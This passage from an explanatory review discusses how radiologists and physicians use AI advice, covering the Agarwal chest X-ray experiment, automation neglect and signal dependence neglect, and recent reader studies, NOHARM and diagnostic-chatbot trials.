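Martin also reports that the AI raised average accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. This analysis covers fifteen findings and scores each answer as right or wrong. The panel judged thirteen of these findings present only 4.3% of the time, so a reader who called them all absent would be right about 96% of the time. A half-point gain on such a measure is consistent with no gain in the main analysis.

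### Objections to the experiment

Because the panel of five specialists could be wrong, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards. They used the panel's average probability without a cut-off, lowered the cut-off from 50% to 30%, dropped cases where the panel was not clearly on one side, and replaced the panel with the other radiologists in the experiment. The AI's average effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9 points, so assistance brought no substantial benefit under any of these standards.

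It is less certain that the AI outperformed the radiologists. When the other participants' readings were the standard, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists if those readings were made with the clinical history, and 48% if they were made without it. This standard may favor the radiologists, who could share habits that the panel and the AI lack. But if it is the better standard, the AI did no better than a typical radiologist, so the team had no AI advantage to lose.

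A second objection is that CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, is much older than current products. Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles the commercial systems that followed and that it outperformed most of their participants. Newer models can have a larger lead over human readers. *ReXVQA* (2025) tested several AI models and three human readers on 200 chest X-rays. The best model, Google's MedGemma, answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, and the best reader answered 77.3%. No reader worked with the AI, so the test doesn't show whether people would make better use of a stronger model. But a better model might give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

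The radiologists also knew that they were reading old cases and that no patient's care depended on their readings. They disagreed with the panel on about 19% of the main findings, as did the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for patient care. This suggests that knowing the cases were old did not make them careless.

A short experiment cannot show what radiologists learn from using an AI for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the scans that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. This drop does not necessarily mean that they were using the AI better.

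A cash incentive for accuracy did not make radiologists detectably more accurate, but it may have made them follow the AI more closely. In two of the three designs, Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus, with better odds for more accurate estimates. Those radiologists moved 5.4 points closer to the AI when they saw its prediction, compared with 3.3 points for the others.

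### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies also scored the AI alone, and some of them used biopsies or years of follow-up instead of an expert panel. The largest, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), included 61 readers from 17 countries and scans of 360 men. Biopsies or surgery established who had significant cancer. Most of the men without it also had a biopsy, and the rest had at least three years of follow-up.

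The radiologists saw a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10 for each patient. Their AUC was 0.882 without the AI and 0.916 with it, which closed 52% of the gap to the AI's own AUC of 0.947. With the AI, they found slightly more cancers and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so the gain did not come merely from flagging more patients.

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Twilt and colleagues found that less experienced readers benefited more from AI. AUC rose by 0.053 among less experienced readers and by 0.018 among experts, defined by the number of prostate scans they had read. In a result that resembles the chest X-ray experiment, readers became more likely to call a scan equivocal when the AI gave it a middling score. For scans that the AI scored 6 out of 10, the share called equivocal rose from 24% to 29%.

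The AI's lead may be smaller on scans from elsewhere. The test scans came from the same international collection on which the AI had already outperformed radiologists, and its developers had trained it on other scans from that collection.

In two smaller studies, radiologists made less use of a better AI. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of children, some of whom had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The AI alone caught 81.7% of these cases. The radiologists caught 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, mostly because one radiologist who had raised many false alarms stopped doing so. The radiologists seem to have accepted the AI's help in ruling out the condition but not in detecting it.

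In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience read breast X-rays, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. Their AUC rose only from 83.0% to 84.0%. The AI's AUC is 88.1% in one of the paper's tables and 85.9% in its text, so the radiologists closed either 18% or 33% of the gap. With the AI's help they caught 59.0% of cancers, while the AI alone caught 80.6%, though with more false alarms.

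*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, also reports small gains. AI raised the AUC of junior residents by 0.008 and of senior residents by 0.027, and either gain could be due to chance. The AI alone had an AUC 0.07 higher than the junior residents and 0.06 higher than the senior residents. It was also 0.02 higher than fully trained consultants, but that difference could be due to chance.

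Two studies suggest that radiologists and AI can do better together than either does alone. In one, *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers looked for strokes that are hard to see on MRI. The AI alone detected 94.1% of the strokes (sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 50.0% of the patients without one (specificity). With the AI's help, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell only from 88.8% to 84.0%. They accepted most of the AI's correct warnings and few of its false ones. By the average of sensitivity and specificity, the readers with AI did better than either the readers or the AI alone. But the AI alone did worse than the readers alone on that measure, as in the bird-photograph experiment.

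The other study, *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), found that radiologists and an AI did better together than either did alone, although the AI was slightly better than even the senior radiologists. Six radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. They were scored by macro-F1, which is higher when readers find more of the images that belong in each category and put fewer others there. The AI alone scored 52.9%. With its help, senior radiologists improved from 51.1% to 55.0%, and mid-level radiologists from 46.1% to 56.4%. The mid-level group may have ended up ahead of the seniors because, with six readers spread over three levels of experience, one person can change a group's average considerably.

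The table compares the studies with all three scores available. For the two studies that report only sensitivity and specificity for the AI alone, it uses the average of those two measures.

| Images and readers | Measure | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, 61 readers | AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 52% |
| Mammograms, 4 junior radiologists | AUC | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.859 or 0.881 | 33% or 18% |
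| Children's abdominal X-rays, 3 radiologists | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 63.4% | 70.3% | 81.7% | 38% |
| Stroke MRI, 5 readers | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 81.7% | 87.3% | 72.1% | AI weaker than readers |
| Mammograms, senior radiologists | Macro-F1 | 51.1% | 55.0% | 52.9% | 210% |
| Mammograms, mid-level radiologists | Macro-F1 | 46.1% | 56.4% | 52.9% | 151% |

Assistance improved the overall score in all of these studies, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment. The prostate study gives the best estimate of how much of the AI's advantage radiologists keep when the AI is better than they are, because it had by far the most readers and did not rely on expert opinion to decide who had cancer. It cannot show why its readers did better than those who worked with CheXpert. Its AI marked the location of the suspected cancer, while CheXpert gave only probabilities, but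 the studies also differed in their diseases, readers and standards for the correct diagnosis.

There is little pooled evidence. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* combined studies of CT scans and estimated sensitivity at 83% for unaided readers, 88% for assisted readers and 89% for AI alone, with nearly equal specificity. By these estimates, AI assistance would give readers most of the AI's small advantage in sensitivity. But only three studies tested assisted readers, compared with 29 results for AI alone, so the difference could come from the scans and readers in each group of studies. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* rates the evidence that AI helps people read X-rays as moderate, but this rating applies only to the direction of the effect. It lists AUC gains of 0.13 to 0.17, much larger than those in the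 prostate study, but the readers were not radiologists.

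## How radiologists weigh the AI against their own reading

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions, but on average their estimates came no closer to the expert panel's verdict. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared how the radiologists revised their estimates with how they should have revised them. They concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and overlooked that it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

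### Updating with odds

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a probability, and it is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

New evidence multiplies the odds of a finding by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of an airspace opacity. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 would have the finding. If the AI gives a high score to 40 of those 100 patients and to 18 of the other 900, the rates are 40% and 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Of the 58 patients with a high score, 40 have the finding, or 69%. Multiplying the initial odds of 1/9 by 20 gives the same answer, because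 odds of 20/9 equal a probability of 69%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. A radiologist who updates correctly adds the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio to their own log-odds.

Real people may give either term too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a more flexible formula, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

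final log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × (own log-odds)

The AI's signal is the probability it displays, and the radiologist's own log-odds come from their estimate without the AI. Updating is correct when b, the weight on the AI's signal, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own log-odds, both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, and in automation bias, b is larger than d. If b and d are equal but below 1, the radiologist's final estimate is too close to 50%, but they don't favor either source.

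The right likelihood ratio for an AI score depends on what the radiologist already knows. If the radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, a high AI score adds less information than it would for someone who had not seen the image. The right ratio compares patients whose X-rays looked equally suspicious to this radiologist. A radiologist who instead uses the ratio for patients in general treats the AI's reading as independent evidence, an error called signal dependence neglect.

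### Estimating the weights

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. Two of the three experimental designs provided 11,420 such pairs from 68 radiologists.

They also needed the likelihood ratio, which nobody can observe directly, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction. Subtracting the radiologist's own log-odds from the model's log-odds gives the amount by which the AI's prediction should have shifted the radiologist's estimate. They used the model only on patients left out of its training, so that it could not rely on memorized cases.

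For a radiologist who ignores the overlap, the calculation uses the AI's prediction without the radiologist's estimate, then subtracts the log-odds of the base rate (the share of all patients who have the finding).

A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may give two different estimates, and this noise would make d look too small. To correct for it, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, which don't share that noise.

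They then compared three versions of the formula. The last column of the table gives the J-statistic, which measures how badly each version fits the data, so lower is better.

| How radiologists treat the AI's prediction | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

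The first version fits far better than the other two, and this is the main statistical evidence for signal dependence neglect. The evidence for automation neglect does not depend on choosing the first version, because b is well below d in all three.

The estimates are also stable. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine-learning method and obtained 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. Including every finding for which the AI gave a prediction left b at 0.26 and raised d to 1.07. However, the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so they had more freedom in choosing which models to compare.

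### Too little weight on the AI

For the patient with a 10% chance of an airspace opacity, suppose the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's reading and favors the finding by 20 to 1. The correct probability is then 69%. But the estimated weight on the AI's evidence, b, is 0.26, so the radiologist treats 20 to 1 as if it were only 2.2 to 1, because 20 to the power of 0.26 is 2.2. The estimated weight on the radiologist's own reading, d, is 0.88, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 1 to 6.9. The product of these two odds corresponds to a final probability of about 24%.

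Whether this matters to the patient depends on how high the probability must be before the radiologist recommends treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this threshold by comparing the radiologists' probabilities with their yes-or-no recommendations. The median radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability exceeds one in three.

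At a 69% probability that the finding is present, the radiologist should clearly recommend follow-up. At 24% they don't, and if the finding is present they miss it. But radiologists' thresholds for recommending follow-up varied widely. About a quarter were below 21%, low enough that the radiologist would recommend follow-up even at 24%, and another quarter were above 56%.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

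A hypothetical example illustrates signal dependence neglect. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding and the AI's probabilities are accurate, so 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability have the finding. If nothing else is known about a patient, a prediction of 30% is evidence for the finding because it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

But this radiologist has already looked at the X-ray and thinks the probability is 50%. When an X-ray looks that suspicious, the AI usually gives an estimate higher than 30%, especially if the finding is present. Suppose that, among patients with such X-rays, the AI gives an estimate of about 30% for 10 in every 100 who have the finding and 15 in every 100 who do not. The right likelihood ratio is then 10/15, or two thirds, and the radiologist should lower the estimate from 50% to 40%.

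A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the ratio of 3.9 instead. With the estimated weights, their estimate rises to about 59% when it should have fallen to 40%. Follow-up is worthwhile at either estimate, so the error does not change this patient's care. But a radiologist who started at 30% would end up at about 40% and recommend follow-up. If the right ratio were again two thirds, the correct estimate would be 22%, and the follow-up would be unnecessary.

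In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the error. A radiologist who gave full weight to the wrong ratio would go from 50% to 79%. Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more could increase the error in such cases unless they also learn to allow for the overlap. This may be why the cash bonus in the experiment seemed to move radiologists closer to the AI without making them detectably more accurate.

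The experiment shows signs of both the overlap and the mistake. Among patients for whom the panel reached the same verdict, radiologists' unaided estimates were higher when the AI's prediction was higher, so the two readings overlapped. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Of the simulated versions, only the one with both mistakes reproduced this rise.

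### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Agarwal and colleagues proved that a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but otherwise updates correctly, never makes worse decisions with it than without it. In the formula, such a radiologist has b below 1, d equal to 1 and the correct likelihood ratio. "Worse" here means a worse expected result given the evidence, since even a well-founded decision can turn out badly for a particular patient.

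The radiologist in the earlier example starts at 10% and recommends follow-up above one in three. The odds have to rise from 1/9 to 1/2, a factor of 4.5, so the radiologist should change the decision whenever the AI's likelihood ratio exceeds 4.5. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, the radiologist changes it only when the ratio exceeds about 325. At ratios between 4.5 and 325, the radiologist makes the same decision as without the AI, when they should have changed it. Above 325, the radiologist changes the decision, as correct updating would, so they never abandon a decision they should have kept.

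Overweighting removes this protection. With b at 2, the radiologist would change the decision at a ratio of only 2.1, and the change would be a mistake at ratios between 2.1 and 4.5. Signal dependence neglect can do harm no matter how much weight the radiologist gives the AI, because the wrong ratio can favor the finding when the right one counts against it.

A d of 0.88 can also do harm, because it pulls the radiologist's own estimate toward 50% even when the AI's prediction adds no information. But with a threshold of one in three, an uninformative prediction would change the decision only for radiologists whose initial estimate was between about 31% and 33%.

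The proof means that underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain why uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate. In simulations of radiologists who made only this mistake, the AI improved accuracy at every level of its predictions.

### How the gains and losses cancel

The same reasoning predicts which readings the AI should improve. For each unaided reading, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the right likelihood ratio and the wrong one, which ignores the overlap. If both ratios move the radiologist's estimate in the same direction, and the wrong one moves it no further than the right one, seeing the AI's prediction should help. If the wrong one moves it further, the radiologist may overshoot, so the AI could help or harm. If the ratios move the estimate in opposite directions, as in the example where it should have fallen from 50% to 40%, the AI should make the reading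 worse.

The table shows how much the radiologists' average error changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's predictions. Negative numbers are improvements. The last three columns show simulated results.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Correct updating | Underweighting only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
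| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, the observed effects nearly cancel, leaving a loss of about 0.2 points.

The simulations also suggest that most of the lost benefit comes from ignoring the overlap rather than from underweighting the AI. With the same weighting, correct updating would reduce the average error by 7.7 points, about a third of the radiologists' error without the AI. Radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still reduce it by 5.4 points, or 70% as much. But this simulation takes its weights from the version of the formula in which b is 0.53, and a lower b would lose more of the benefit.

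Some of the 7.7 points would come from correcting radiologists' tendency to estimate too high, which a hospital could do without any AI predictions. Radiologists' estimates averaged 23%, although the panel considered only about 15% of these findings present. The simulation of correct updating uses a machine-learning model trained on the panel's verdicts, so it also corrects for this overestimation.

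The simulation with both mistakes correctly predicts whether the radiologists gained or lost in each group, but not by how much. It predicts a gain of 1.8 points in a group where they gained 9.5, and almost no loss in the largest group, where they lost 3.2.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers sorted the readings. They used the radiologist's unaided estimate both to group the readings and to measure the change in error, so an unusually good or poor unaided estimate could look like an effect of the AI. This problem does not affect the finding that uncertain AI predictions did harm, because there the researchers sorted the cases by the AI's prediction, which was the same for every radiologist.

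### Taking the stated probabilities at face value

The estimates of b and d assume that the probabilities radiologists report on the slider are the ones they believe. But a radiologist may report 30% for patients of whom only 15% have the finding, and still be good at distinguishing patients who have it from those who don't. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after adjusting the radiologists' unaided estimates to match how often the panel considered the finding present.

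The version with signal dependence neglect still fit much better than the other two. However, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. With these weights, the radiologists underreact to the AI and to their own reading almost equally, and little automation neglect remains.

If the radiologist's 10% is an adjusted probability and the AI's evidence is 20 to 1, the new weights give 60% instead of 24%, and the radiologist recommends follow-up. In the example of overlapping evidence, the new weights raise the estimate from 50% to 69%, rather than to 59%, so the mistake is larger. The experiment's evidence is therefore stronger that radiologists ignored the overlap than that they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

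The weights are also averages. Agarwal and colleagues estimated them separately for each radiologist and found considerable variation, so the worked examples describe only a typical radiologist. This variation could help explain why, in Martin's reanalysis, radiologists with better-calibrated confidence gained somewhat more from the AI than equally accurate colleagues.

### Other rules radiologists might follow

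Agarwal and colleagues found that their formula fit the data better than a rule in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed finding. This rule would explain why uncertain predictions raised the radiologists' estimates. But a radiologist who followed it would never lower an estimate, and the radiologists did lower theirs on average when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

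Radiologists may instead move part of the way toward the AI's number. This is harder to rule out, because a radiologist who did so would also raise a low estimate after an uncertain prediction and lower a high estimate after a confident negative one. The two explanations give different results when the AI's prediction is above the base rate but below the radiologist's estimate. In the example with a base rate of 10%, a radiologist at 50% who moved partway toward the AI's 30% would correctly lower the estimate, while one who ignored the overlap would raise it.

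The researchers addressed such alternatives by adding squared terms to their formula, which let the weights change with the strength of the evidence. The boundary between recommending follow-up and not recommending it hardly moved, so the simpler formula seems to describe the radiologists' decisions well enough.

The formula did much worse in an experiment with members of the public. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of 160 people and asked them to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) After each estimate, participants learned whether the AI considered the person more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. They were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right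 76.3% of the time. The advice therefore closed about 30% of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's.

Kovach and colleagues fitted the log-odds formula to these answers and estimated a weight of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's own estimate, which is again automation neglect. But the formula captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how people revised their estimates, while two other rules each captured more than 90%.

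Under one rival rule, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%, the nearest estimate that agrees. Participants left 79% of their estimates unchanged. When the AI disagreed with participants who were almost sure that a person was under 21, their average estimate moved from 2.5% to 31.8%. For a starting estimate of 2.5%, the rival rule predicts about 29%, and the fitted log-odds formula predicts only about 10%.

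This result does not carry over directly to the radiologists, who had professional training and saw exact probabilities. When the AI gives an exact probability, the rival explanation is that people move a fixed fraction of the way toward the AI's number, and this is the hardest explanation to exclude for the radiologists. But Kovach and colleagues note that in the original 2023 working paper on the radiologists, the log-odds formula with signal dependence neglect fit better than eleven other models.

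Kovach and colleagues also explain why signal dependence neglect is difficult to test. To update correctly, a participant would need to know both how often the AI is right overall and how often it is right about photographs that look the same to them. Without that information, almost any revision could be correct for someone. Agarwal and colleagues could estimate it because they had thousands of readings and a panel's verdict on every patient. They still had to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities captured everything that the radiologist and the AI had both drawn from the X-ray.

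Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about why the radiologists updated as they did. A radiologist who reasons perfectly but underestimates the AI's accuracy would also give it too little weight. If such beliefs were the whole problem, accurate information about the AI should help. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how often the AI was right, overall and separately for people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates much as the others did, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

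## Where correct AI suggestions are lost before the physician's final answer

In the chest X-ray experiment, the software showed radiologists the AI's prediction automatically. Physicians who use a chatbot, by contrast, have to consult it, ask a good question, see a correct answer, accept that answer and write it down. A correct suggestion can be lost at any of these five steps. If 80% of correct suggestions survived each step, only 33% would reach the final answer.

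The first three steps determine whether the physician sees a correct answer, and the last two determine whether the physician's final answer includes it. If a trial reports only the scores of unaided physicians, assisted physicians and the AI alone, readers cannot distinguish these two kinds of loss, which need different remedies. For example, better prompts help a physician who asked a vague question, but not one who reads the right diagnosis and prefers another.

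### Studies that skip some of the steps

Some trials rule out certain steps as the point where correct suggestions were lost. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, every assisted physician whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, so few correct answers can have been lost because physicians didn't consult it. Goh and colleagues instead blamed the physicians' prompts. In the nephrology trial, the researchers gave physicians the AI's suggestions, so the remaining gap between the assisted physicians and GPT-5 alone probably arose after the physicians had seen its advice.

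Even a complete question may not produce a correct answer. *First, do NOHARM* rewrote test cases by changing details that did not affect the right treatment, such as an item in the patient's medical history. Every language model it tested scored lower on the rewritten cases. Two physicians who describe the same patient differently may therefore get different advice. A chatbot may also repeat a diagnosis that the physician included in the question.

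Physicians are most likely to leave out suggestions they accepted when the task is open-ended. A physician writing a treatment plan may agree with ten suggestions and mention only six, while a physician who has to name one diagnosis will write down whichever one they accept.

### The NOHARM study of physicians

The broadest evidence on these steps comes from the randomized study in *First, do NOHARM*, in which 101 American physicians worked both with and without AI. The NOHARM test cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed identifying details and sometimes filled in missing facts, but kept much of the original messages' uncertainty.

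All the physicians were attendings in general fields, mainly internal medicine (46), family medicine (32) and emergency medicine (21). In April 2026, each wrote assessments and treatment plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources: web search and medical references, but no AI.
- AI-assisted: a chat window with GPT-5.4, which at the time outscored every other model on these cases when it had the researchers' prompt.
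- Any resource: whatever the physician liked, including chatbots and commercial AI products for clinicians.

This produced 606 responses, 202 under each condition.

The researchers scored the responses against a list of 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, had rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An AI grader matched each plan to the list and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

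The main score, a severity-weighted F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of a plan's actions that the experts considered appropriate. Recall is the proportion of appropriate actions that the plan included. The score weights errors by their possible harm, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate errors or 24 mild ones.

Physicians scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked, than when they used conventional resources. Both gains were statistically significant, though the researchers call them modest. Assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone on the same 100 cases. The models' prompt encouraged complete recommendations, but so did the physicians' instructions, which were nearly identical apart from the length requested.

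Part of the shortfall came from physicians who did not use the AI. Of the 101 physicians, 72 sent at least one message to the GPT-5.4 chat window. They used it on 222 cases in all, or about three each, out of at most four on which the rules allowed AI. The other 29 never used it, although some of them may have used a different AI product when they had the choice.

OpenEvidence (2026), which makes an AI search tool for clinicians, reported in a press release that physicians in the any-resource condition used its product for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots for 19.8%. Physicians therefore used outside AI for at most 42.1% of their responses.

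When some physicians don't consult the AI, the average gain for the whole group falls. If GPT-5.4 improved a plan by 10 points whenever physicians consulted it, and they consulted it for 60% of their plans, the average gain would be 6 points. The study found a larger difference when it compared responses by whether the physician had used AI. However, that comparison isn't randomized, so it can't show how much non-users would have gained. Physicians who choose to consult an AI may be more thorough to begin with, or may consult it on different kinds of cases.

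Physicians who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, with a range from one to nine. The average is close to the two questions that physicians typically asked in the study by McDuff and colleagues. Plans written after longer conversations scored no higher. This is only weak evidence that follow-up questions don't help, because physicians probably ask more of them when a case is hard.

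The transcripts show that physicians frequently left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. They also included appropriate actions that it had missed. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same conversations.

### How much the missing suggestions were worth

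The calculation does not establish that the teams would have outperformed the AI alone if physicians had kept the good advice they discarded, partly because the score rewards combining any two reasonable plans. Adding actions to a plan can never lower its recall, and it lowers precision only if enough of the additions are bad.

The table gives an invented example of a case with 20 equally weighted appropriate actions. The physician and the AI make different mistakes, and nine of the appropriate actions are identified by only one of them.

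| Plan | Appropriate actions included | Inappropriate actions included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 10 of 20 | 1 | 0.65 |
| AI | 13 of 20 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Both combined | 16 of 20 | 3 | 0.82 |

The combined plan contains every mistake that either of them made, and it still scores highest. Two physicians who pooled their plans might gain in the same way, and so might two AI systems. *First, do NOHARM* also tested AI-only teams, and plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher when a different model reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own. Some of the calculated benefit of adding GPT-5.4's suggestions may therefore come from having a second opinion of any kind.

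The combined plans also had to beat only GPT-5.4 "as used", meaning the advice it gave in reply to the physicians' own questions. A physician who is sure of the diagnosis and asks only about a dose will get a reply about the dose. That reply would score low as a full treatment plan, so adding the physician's work would improve it greatly. GPT-5.4 with the researchers' prompt is probably harder to beat, since prompts that asked for completeness raised the scores of general-purpose models.

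The list of actions may also favor AI systems. The researchers created it by asking eight language models for good and bad suggestions, and four of the eight came from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.4. Human experts rated the suggestions, so a model's suggestion did not automatically count as appropriate. But the experts could rate only what was on the list, so a physician received no credit for a sensible action that none of the eight models had proposed.

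Physicians may also have had good reasons for leaving out some of the AI's suggestions. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient and were told to ignore cost and the burden on the health system, so a physician who skips a marginally useful test to save the patient money loses points. The researchers reply that many wasteful actions fall into the "uncertain" range of the scale, where they have little effect on the score.

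Other omissions may be due to brevity. For a simple urinary tract infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice about when to come back. Most physicians would give a patient that advice but not think to write it in a test response. The researchers acknowledge that their grader may count an implied action as an omission.

These objections make the value of the missing suggestions uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero. Specialists judged those actions appropriate, and because of the weighting, even many trivial omissions have little effect on the score. Researchers could show each physician the omitted items afterward and ask whether they had rejected them, forgotten them or thought them too obvious to write down. If physicians added most of the items to the plan once reminded, they would not have needed persuading.

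### Specialists who saw the AI's diagnosis

A smaller study comes closer to isolating physicians' acceptance of AI suggestions. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, many of them very rare. PULSE is a language model trained further on medical text. It generates eight lists of possible diagnoses, searches the medical literature for the diagnoses that appear most often, and then selects a leading diagnosis and some alternatives.

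Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases on their own, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. They did not have to decide whether to consult the AI or what to ask it, and had to write down only a short list of diagnoses. So when PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first and a specialist still missed it, the specialist had almost certainly seen it and not accepted it.

PULSE's leading diagnosis was correct in 47 of 82 cases (57.3%). The five junior specialists averaged 34.6% without it and scored between 47.6% and 56.1% after seeing its output. Measured from the group's unaided average, they gained between 57% and 95% of PULSE's advantage. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, physicians gained only 18% of the AI's advantage in choosing a leading diagnosis.

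Huang and colleagues report that the five specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses. PULSE was also wrong in many of those cases, so correcting fewer than half of them does not mean the specialists usually ignored the AI. The paper does not report how often PULSE was wrong in these cases, so readers have to estimate the acceptance rate from its other figures.

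An average specialist first got about 28 cases right and 54 wrong, then corrected about 22 of the 54, taking the middle of the reported range. PULSE was right in 47 cases. Each specialist's final diagnosis was also right in 37 to 43 of those, so each specialist ended up wrong in only 4 to 10 cases that PULSE got right.

If 7 is typical, PULSE was right in roughly 29 of the 54 cases that the specialist first got wrong, and the specialist adopted its answer in about 22 of those 29, or three quarters. This estimate assumes that the corrections came from PULSE's leading diagnosis and that the reported rates cover all initially wrong diagnoses. One of the paper's captions defines the rates that way, but the main text seems to limit them to cases where the specialist and PULSE disagreed.

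The specialists therefore lost some correct diagnoses after seeing them, but far fewer than the correction rates suggest. They may not have recognized which of PULSE's answers were right, since someone who simply follows an AI will also accept nearly all of its correct answers. Of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, each specialist ended up with the correct diagnosis in at most three.

The study also had no group that reconsidered the cases without PULSE, so some of the corrections may have come from a second look. Five specialists are too few to represent physicians in general.

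Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output alongside the case from the start. They varied much more in how they used it than the earlier group did. Each gave a wrong diagnosis in 6 to 20 cases where PULSE was right, and a correct one in 3 to 14 cases where PULSE was wrong. But the two groups were made up of different physicians, so the timing may not explain the difference.

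### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses at more of the steps, in an experiment with members of the public. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and asked them to decide how urgently the patient needed care and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

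When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, the models did so in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. More than half of the drop therefore occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

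Incomplete questions contributed to the earlier part of the drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

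The later losses may reflect how hard it was to choose among the models' suggestions. Models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants did hardly better than if they had chosen at random.

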